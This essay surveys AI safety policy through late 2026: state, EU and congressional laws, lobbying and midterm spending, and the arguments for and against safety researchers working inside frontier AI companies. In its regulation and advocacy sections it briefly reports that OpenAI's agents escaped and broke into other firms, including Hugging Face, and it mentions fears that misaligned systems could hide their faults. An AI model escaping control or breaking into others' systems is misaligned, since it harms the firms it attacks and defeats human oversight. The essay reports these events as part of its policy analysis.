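| UK AI Security Institute | Founded November 2023 | Tests models without a law |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 | Opposed law blocked |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Introduced July 2026, in committee | Attention |

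SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Besides publishing their safety plans and protecting whistleblowers, they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. New York's law is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also requires annual audits, so the state doesn't have to rely on a company's own claim that it follows its plan.

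The EU can impose much larger fines. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. A fine that size could change a company's decision about a release, provided the Commission is willing to impose it.

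Britain has no comparable statute. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the companies' permission, and companies don't have to wait for the results before releasing a model. Even without a statute, the testing reduces risk if the institute finds a flaw and the company fixes it.

There is little evidence of reduced risk anywhere. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into other firms in July 2026. The law requires companies to describe their safeguards but doesn't specify which ones they must have, so it could hardly have prevented the break-ins. Many companies already had safety frameworks, but the law now stops a Californian company from quietly dropping its framework when a competitor gets ahead. That could matter a great deal under pressure, but it is hard to name a release that a company has delayed because of it.

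### Congress and the state laws

The clearest federal victory was a defensive one on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Since then the Trump administration has pursued preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, through other means. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and cut off some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. None of these measures is a statute, and 36 state attorneys general have jointly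 opposed broad preemption.

On 4 June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier companies would publish safety plans, hire licensed independent auditors every six months, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office that works with the companies voluntarily, would get a legal basis and $300 million over three years. In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

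The draft treats a risk as catastrophic if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This low threshold lets regulators hear about smaller accidents before larger ones happen, but it also means that a law on catastrophic risk may mostly cover events a country could recover from.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

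The rules for frontier companies went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which he and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would license independent organisations to verify companies' safety work, and it would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill's strongest power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

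Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. Its "floor preemption" would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep stricter ones. The bill would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

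From January 2027 Democrats will hold both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need four Republican votes. They would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which they don't have. Losing Obernolte's support could therefore hurt the bill's chances more than stronger wording would help.

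More ambitious bills are further from passing. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. It comes closer than anything else in Congress to the halt that MIRI wants, though it would bind only the United States. Representative Ted Lieu plans an AI Kill Switch Act that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. These efforts are evidence that Congress is paying attention to AI. McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick route to a law, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

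### The opposition

The best-funded opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million amid protests from OpenAI staff, after the network helped defeat a candidate who had written an AI safety law.

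Companies also lobby directly and through trade groups. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying for 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total, and the older technology companies spend far more. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposes individual state bills. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The association also estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

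Anthropic's position is less clear. It is a major backer of Public First, a rival super PAC network that wants stronger safeguards. But Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the company was privately circulating a draft federal bill that would make it very hard for anyone to stop a reckless developer. Under the leaked text, only the Commerce Secretary could seek to halt a training run, and would have to persuade a single federal court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The judge would owe the regulator no deference, and an order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly meet the standard.

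The draft would also have barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which make up most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Another clause lists the power to halt a dangerous model among those that states would lose. The leaked text doesn't connect that clause to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would technically keep the power, though Wiblin finds it hard to see what the clause is for if not to remove it.

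Wiblin concedes that Anthropic had an understandable reason to distrust federal discretion. It has fought with the Trump administration all year, and hostile officials could use a broad stop power to extract political favours. But he argues that this is a reason to leave the power with the states, or at least to let state attorneys general petition the same court. Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Dario Amodei admitted that the company could have handled it better. The company says it will rewrite the preemption language so that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but it has not offered to let them stop a training run.

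The FRONTIER Act's stop power would also apply only once a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that otherwise welcomed the bill, wants the government to have tools it can use earlier. If misaligned systems hide their faults, as Kokotajlo fears, a rule triggered only by visible danger could apply too late.

### The November 2026 midterms

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of its 48 candidates, with two races still uncalled. Other tallies of spending are lower, probably because they leave out money that no one can tie to a particular race.

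The win rates are weak evidence of either side's influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Backing a winner also doesn't guarantee their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

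The most expensive contest over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it. Other politicians may still have concluded that writing an AI law attracts well-funded opponents.

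Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote a state AI law in Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help, though Democrats won almost everywhere that year. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The nickname suggests that voters there were concerned about data centers, not misaligned superintelligence.

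Voters passed 44 local measures restricting data centres in the 2026 midterms, nearly half of them in Ohio, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), though counts vary slightly. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Keith Durkin, who studies public opinion at Ohio Northern University, said the main concerns were rising electricity bills and the power grid. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use. An organiser in northern Florida told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

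In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of extinction would give the same answer. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good, a view that could also reflect concerns about jobs, chatbots or children. Politicians can treat these results as permission to regulate AI, and many evidently have, but the results don't show which regulations voters want.

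Opposition to data centres could in theory slow AI development whatever the motive, but so far it hasn't slowed it much. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts more than 300 local bans in the US but only three delayed projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts companies expect to bring online by 2027. Developers blocked in one place can also build in the next county or abroad.

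### Whether advocacy caused any of it

Most lobbying campaigns fail to change the law. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington around the turn of the century. Policy on about 60% of them was the same four years later. The richer side did not win much more often than the poorer one, partly because wealthy groups were often on both sides. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

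These findings suggest that whoever defends the status quo has the advantage. In 2025 that was the opponents of the moratorium, because states already had the power to regulate AI and Congress would have had to act to remove it. On the FRONTIER Act it is the companies, which can win by stalling the bill in one chamber. States pass a somewhat larger share of their bills than Congress does. By the trade association's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%, and most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

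Most proposed safety laws fail, but when one passes, safety advocates may not be the reason. To judge their influence, one can check who drafted the text, who changed their position and when, what else was happening at the time, and whether similar places without a campaign passed similar laws. California is the best place to test this.

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction risk. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required its developer to keep the ability to shut it down and to submit to outside audits. The state could have sued a careless developer over mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it selected models by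 their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their use was.

Newsom also announced a group of experts to advise on better rules. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* calls this a "big comeback" for Wiener.

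The timing strongly supports crediting the SB 1047 campaign. Newsom set up the expert group when he vetoed the bill, and the senator behind the bill later carried the group's recommendations into law. Without the campaign, there would have been no veto and probably no report.

There are other possible explanations for SB 53's passage. By 2025 the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks, and the EU was about to require more than California did. A governor who wanted a record on AI might have signed a similar bill anyway. Wiener had also removed most of what the companies fought in 2024 (the shutdown requirement, the audits and the liability provisions), and Anthropic endorsed the result.

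New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without an earlier veto in the state, so a state didn't need to go through its own defeat first. But the act borrowed heavily from SB 1047, so it is weak evidence of what would happen without the Californian campaign. SB 53 gave New York a text that a governor would sign, but it also gave Governor Kathy Hochul a reason to weaken the RAISE Act. Before signing the act, she cut it back to bring it closer to SB 53, removing, among other things, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

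The 2024 campaign probably deserves much of the credit for SB 53 passing when it did. It deserves much less credit for any reduction in risk, because the provisions that survived were the ones the companies objected to least. Suppose such a law would have had a 30% chance of passing by the end of 2025 without the campaign. The campaign would then get credit for 70% of the law's effect, which may be very small.

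Accidents may also account for some of the progress credited to advocates. The Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) links the favorable moment for the FRONTIER Act to blunders by AI companies, including the escape of OpenAI's agents. But Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft in early June, before the July break-in. The incident can therefore help explain why colleagues took an interest in the bill, but not why the bill existed. This fits Alexander's point about having a plan ready before the crisis.

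The bill's use of licensed verifiers is a more traceable case of influence. Fathom, a small organisation, developed that model and promoted it to legislators across the country, and the bill adopts it. This is better evidence than a press release claiming victory, although the account here comes from Fathom's own press release. The influence so far is limited to the wording of a bill still in committee.

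The effects of protest are harder to measure, because protests happen where people already care about the issue. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) addressed this problem by comparing areas where it rained with areas that stayed dry on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held rallies across the United States. Dry areas had bigger rallies. The following year they had more Republican votes, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. So protest can influence legislators. But AI protests are far smaller, and unlike the Tea Party, AI protesters have not held hundreds of rallies on one day and do not have a single party to pressure.

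### What advocacy can cost

The Great American AI Act divided people who want AI to be safe. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First, said that limiting what states can do would be "a generational mistake" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). His organisation ran ads against Trahan. According to Anton Leicht's *The Flood*, the ads didn't mention the draft's safety provisions but emphasised links between preemption and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

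Leicht liked the draft but thinks it would probably have failed anyway. He worries that the next politician who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the usual allies on privacy or copyright has now seen what happens to people who propose a compromise. He attributes the hard line to the coalition that defeated the moratorium in 2025, most of whose members would never trade state laws for rules on frontier models. Advocates relied on that large coalition to block a bill and now can't easily use it to pass one.

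Trahan has since moved towards her critics on preemption. The ads may have contributed, but Democrats had also just won both chambers, which gave her less need to compromise. The ads may also have put off other potential sponsors who never said so. If Obernolte leaves, the critics will have a stronger bill that no longer has a Republican author.

Rules backed by only one party tend to last only as long as that party holds power. Biden's executive order required companies training the largest models to tell the government and share their safety test results. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races of 2026 lost, so advocates will have fewer of them to work with in the next Congress. But AI safety isn't yet an exclusively Democratic cause. In Utah, Republican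 state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's and withdrew it this year. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he plans to bring it back. He opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Rules can also become outdated as the technology changes. If algorithms improve as fast as MIRI's team assumes, in two years a developer could match a model at SB 53's threshold with a ninth of the computation and fall outside the law. California's legislators foresaw this and told a state department to recommend updates every year, but the legislature has to pass them, and until it does, legislators can say they have dealt with AI.

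The long-running dispute about protest became much more bitter in April 2026, after someone attacked the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Critics blamed talk of extinction for encouraging violence. Protest organisers condemned the attack and pointed to their commitment to peaceful methods. The critics have a point, because someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may think anything is justified. But Hinton, Hubinger and other respected researchers also warn of extinction, so the objection, if it is sound, applies to their warnings as well as to protests.

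Violence seems to harm the cause it is meant to serve. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow compared American counties near Black-led protests in the 1960s. Peaceful protests nearby raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by around two percentage points. Where protesters turned violent, white voters moved towards the Republicans, possibly by enough to decide the 1968 election. The attack on Altman's house differs from those mass civil rights protests because it was a single crime that no protest group had called for. Opponents of regulation can still use the attack to make lawful campaigners look dangerous, which makes it harder for cautious legislators to meet those campaigners.

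## The argument for working in and with AI companies, and the argument for leaving

Congress may take years to pass a law that could stop a dangerous training run, if it ever does. Until then a handful of companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it, so some people who fear a catastrophe go to work for those companies or advise them. Their case has four premises:

1. A few companies will take the decisions that matter.
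2. People with access to those companies can change the decisions.
3. A more careful company at the frontier improves what its rivals and governments do.
4. These gains exceed the harm from speeding up AI and making its development look respectable.

Not every job depends on all four premises. A researcher who finds a way to catch deceptive models lowers the risk even if her employer is reckless. The third premise matters most for people whose work mainly makes the company more successful, since their case for working there depends on that success being good for the world.

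### Who takes the decisions, and who can change them

People on both sides mostly accept the first premise as a description of the present. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, objected because it is true. He wrote in his resignation thread that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack" (quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*). Companies also make many of these decisions out of public view. Joe Benton's *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. In that case, its employees might be the only people able to object in time.

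The second premise is harder to defend. An employee can influence a company by doing safety work that it uses, by persuading managers, or by being too valuable to ignore. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) makes a good case for doing safety work inside a company, where a researcher can get stronger models, more computing power and better-informed collaborators than elsewhere. 80,000 Hours is much less hopeful about persuasion. It thinks that changing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, and that managers listen far more to critics who are high performers and spend almost all their time on their jobs. An employee whose job is to make models more capable would therefore have to earn influence by speeding up the development she worries about.

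Safety staff can also lose their access. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence. In spring 2024 several senior members left, reportedly because the team hadn't received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, OpenAI gave each of them a different, weak reason, then said there had been a bigger breach of trust without saying what it was.

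New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese account of these interviews (不懂经, 2026), staff describe leaders who listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. People who quit are a skewed sample, because those who won their arguments with management had less reason to resign and talk to a magazine.

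A job can also change how the employee thinks. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. High pay makes this worse, especially when a company releases shares only to staff who stay. 80,000 Hours advises anyone who takes such a job to keep friends and savings outside the company and to be ready to quit.

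### One job offer, worked through

Suppose a machine learning engineer, Ana, has an offer from a frontier AI company and another from a safety nonprofit. Whether she should join the company depends on what the next-best candidate would do in the job, what each of them would do without the job, and how much the work speeds up AI capabilities. The numbers below are invented. A positive unit is a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and a negative unit is an equal increase.

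| | Safety role: Ana accepts | Safety role: Ana declines | Capabilities role: Ana accepts | Capabilities role: Ana declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gains from whoever holds the post | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed-up and respectability | −2 | −2 | −12 | −10 |
| Work elsewhere by whoever doesn't hold it | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | −11 | −4 |

Ana improves the total by only 1 unit by accepting the safety role, because the other candidate is nearly as good and Ana would otherwise have done useful work at the nonprofit. That is less than the 8 units of good she seems to do in the role, which are 10 units of safety work minus 2 units of harm. The speed-up doesn't affect her choice, because the other candidate would have caused it too.

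Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the other candidate would leave AI safety altogether after losing out to Ana, accepting gives a total of 8 and declining gives 12, so she should go to the nonprofit. If the post would stay empty for lack of another suitable candidate, accepting gives 8 and declining gives 6, so she should take it. But then she is responsible for the whole speed-up, and if that were 5 units instead of 2, the nonprofit would be the better choice.

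The example assumes that in the capabilities role she is better than the other candidate at making models more powerful, so she does more harm. She also argues for caution at work, which he wouldn't do, and if she gets the job he writes ordinary software instead. Accepting makes the total 7 units worse, mostly because she gives up her safety work. Her influence on colleagues would have to be worth 8 units, not 1, for her to break even.

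People often defend capabilities work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. In the example, someone else would have caused 10 of the 12 units of speed-up, but the work Ana would have done at the nonprofit is still lost. 80,000 Hours also thinks the defence is weak because a job offer is evidence that the person would do the work better than the runner-up, and because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent. If they are, an extra hire means extra work gets done. If the capabilities job would otherwise stay empty, Ana makes things 17 units worse by taking it.

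One anonymous adviser to 80,000 Hours made a different argument for taking capabilities jobs. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would enlarge the field by about a 6,000th, while the experience might make her a leader in AI safety. This estimate is right only if she has an average effect on a very large field. The teams that train frontier models are much smaller, and companies pay their members so much because they expect far more than average from them. 80,000 Hours doesn't reject the argument, but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

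The example also counts every speed-up as harmful, which may be wrong. If AI research slowed while companies went on accumulating chips, later progress could be faster and leave less time to study systems that are close to dangerous. OpenAI has made a version of this argument for moving quickly. 80,000 Hours points out that Sam Altman's large ventures to increase the supply of computing power raise doubts about whether he means it.

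### Which jobs 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours recommends technical safety research, some governance research, designing a company's safety policies, and information security, which includes stopping thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). It discourages people from working on bigger models, better architectures or better hardware, and from taking most posts in business, product, marketing, communications, fundraising and sales. It makes an exception for people who trust the company's leadership enough to feel very good about helping the company succeed. Some support jobs are also useful, such as running operations for a safety team.

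80,000 Hours guesses that scaling up models speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI more than fine-tuning them or building applications does, although good products also attract investment. It thinks security work is probably valuable at any company, while the value of communications work depends heavily on whether the company deserves to be believed. It also considers what people learn and the contacts they make in these jobs a major benefit for someone early in a career.

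80,000 Hours first published the advice in June 2023 and rewrote it in 2024 because events of the previous year had made it more worried about such jobs. OpenAI's board had fired Altman for alleged dishonesty, but he returned and the board was replaced. The team that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power had also dissolved. In the new version, 80,000 Hours concluded that "it's complicated". By then there were also many more good jobs outside the companies, at government institutes, nonprofits and universities.

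The written guide tells employees of AI companies to pick their battles, since some fights could hurt their chances of promotion. In late 2026 Wiblin went further: he wants staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. He thinks this works because many insiders want to do the right thing and because companies fear losing talent if staff come to see them as the villains.

80,000 Hours discloses a possible conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

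### Whether careful developers should lead

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to build a company that put safety first. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they believed they couldn't lead on safety with theory and papers alone and also had to build advanced models. Dario Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which safety techniques developed by the leading companies spread to the others. A careful leading company could also warn governments credibly about dangers in its own systems, or use early AI systems to improve security and alignment.

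There is some evidence for this. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 safety framework appears to have influenced those that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted over the following year. In September 2026, when Amodei called for frontier companies to slow down, Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed support, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. Mark Zuckerberg stopped short of endorsing an industry-wide slowdown, and President Trump called the renewed safety concerns a "hoax". So a careful company may be better at influencing its rivals, or at least their public statements, than at influencing a hostile government. The July break-in at Hugging Face had also alarmed the industry, so the executives' support wasn't entirely due to Amodei.

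In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the reasoning that drives developers to stay ahead. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They argue that the case for racing to build it first rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it while rivals don't would give an actor the power to dominate everyone else, it matters greatly who gets that power, and others are racing or will. Anyone who accepts all four seems to face a prisoner's dilemma.

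In the table below, higher numbers are better for you. The first column of numbers is the philosophers' illustration of the racing view. The second is an invented variation that subtracts 2 points when one side races and 3 when both do, because a catastrophe would hurt both the winner and the loser.

| What the two sides do | Racing view | With shared catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
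| You race, your rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| You hold back, your rival races | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |

On the racing view, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. When the shared risk is taken into account, each side does better by holding back unless its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They also think that cooperation and careful deterrence can change what the rival does.

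They also argue that solving alignment would leave several other dangers. Whoever controlled an obedient AGI could misuse it. A country that feared losing the race to AGI could start a war to stop whoever was ahead. Rapid disruption could make societies collapse, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems that followed their instructions. A careful company that won the race might prevent a takeover by its own AI without making a preventive war any less likely.

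The paper is mainly about states pursuing their own interests, so it applies imperfectly to Anthropic. The company can say it only needs to stay close enough to the front for rivals to copy its methods and for its researchers to study the newest models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves list alignment researchers' need for advanced models among the arguments for moving fast. But to outsiders, keeping up with a race may look the same as taking part in it. 80,000 Hours observes that even companies with a social mission have to build ever more powerful AI to carry it out.

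The two philosophers wrote in 2025 that a race to AGI had not yet begun. Coxon, Benton and Bengio all now say that one is under way, at least between companies. If they are right, a company that expects its rivals to race regardless has a reason to race too, unless it can get them to agree to slow down. The third premise therefore depends on what a careful company does with its position. Staying at the frontier could be worthwhile if the company pushes its rivals towards an enforceable agreement, but it would be joining the race if it used their recklessness as a reason to speed up.

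A careful developer might also do harm by making it respectable to build AI. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira made this argument. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, but argued that if even they are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but agreed it would be better if nobody were heading towards superintelligence.

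A well-known critic of AI companies who joins one adds more to its respectability than a new graduate does. Outside advisers can also add respectability. Anthropic invited religious thinkers to discuss the morals of its models. According to 不懂经, the company wouldn't say how their views affected its decisions, and one guest suspected that it wanted the religious credentials. Respectability doesn't convince everyone, though. White House adviser David Sacks has dismissed Anthropic's warnings as a way to get regulation that suits it. Albergotti thinks the company's leaders are sincere, but a company that profits from AI will always have trouble proving it.

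### Why people left in autumn 2026

Coxon, 27, left because he didn't want to be complicit. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He told New York Magazine that he might be really afraid of the models his team would train next. In his thread he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had grasped them, but believed they had to develop advanced AI first because no one else would act responsibly.

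Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead it to skip steps in its oversight. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had no financial stake in exaggerating the power of Anthropic's technology.

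On the example's figures, Coxon's choice to leave was easy because he was in a capabilities role. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger stayed at the company. Two people who agree about the danger can both be right about whether to stay in their own jobs, if one makes models more powerful and the other tries to align them.

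Forlini's (2026) complaint that Coxon frightened people without saying what to do is a bit unfair. Coxon called for agreements between American companies to control the pace of development, and Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his suggestion of "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In the Turkish version of the thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he is optimistic about coordination and says that anyone who rushes alignment should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. The complaint does fit one of the other former employees in 不懂经's account, who planned to stop taking part, resign and tell people roughly why, but had no idea what came after that.

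Benton objected that competition leaves safety staff with too little influence. He argues that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. He thinks Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. In a letter published on 8 October, Bengio goes further, writing that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. If Benton and Bengio are right, better managers wouldn't solve the problem, because they would face the same competition.

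Benton also thought he could do more good elsewhere and arranged to join METR, the independent evaluator. He doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is advancing. Independent assessors could show governments that pace. He would consider it a success even to hold progress at its current pace. He also points out that companies agreeing to slow down together currently risk prosecution or lawsuits under antitrust law. His choice makes most sense for someone with the skills to evaluate frontier models, and only if companies let evaluators see enough.

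Bengio's letter is partly a job advertisement for work outside the companies, though he admits that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he says the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He told researchers that LawZero and groups like it lack time "and people like you". A researcher could agree with everything he says about the companies and still doubt that LawZero will produce a competitive system before the companies produce a dangerous one.

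Shaya Zarkesh made a different criticism of Anthropic in an open letter to former colleagues on 1 December, about three months after he left. According to IT之家's summary, *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, he argued that the belief that Anthropic must stay ahead is itself harmful. Anthropic keeps pushing the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He worried that this gives people at Anthropic a reason to keep thinking the worst of their rivals, above all Altman and OpenAI. He complained that Amodei had dismissed an important OpenAI safety disclosure in a single sentence, and said it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you want to influence.

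This directly attacks the third premise, though Zarkesh praised the company's research, its work on regulation and the sacrifices it has made for safety. He also admitted that he himself had been too prejudiced against Altman. He wants Altman and Amodei to spend more time talking. But Zarkesh accepts that distrust of OpenAI stems from past events, and friendlier leaders would still need some way to check each other's promises. The day after his letter, Amodei announced measures to slow the development of Anthropic's next model.

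Not every departure is evidence against working on safety inside the companies. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic the same week, worried about a series of crises, and planned to study poetry, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Some of the people New York Magazine interviewed objected to military work, and others thought they could study unemployment better from outside.

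The next person to resign can't expect as much attention as Coxon, whose post had more than 150 million views within two days. Fortune (2026) attributes much of this to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March. There was no such backlash to amplify Geoffrey Hinton's warning when he left Google in 2023. People may also learn little from a twentieth resignation letter that they hadn't already learned from Coxon's.

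### The case for staying

Benton, who left, describes the main objection to leaving. Many of his former colleagues fear that if they quit, less conscientious people will replace them. Suppose 30 people on a team of 100 would refuse to start a training run they considered reckless. If 20 of them resign beforehand and the company replaces them with people who would go ahead, only 10 objectors remain when the run is due to start.

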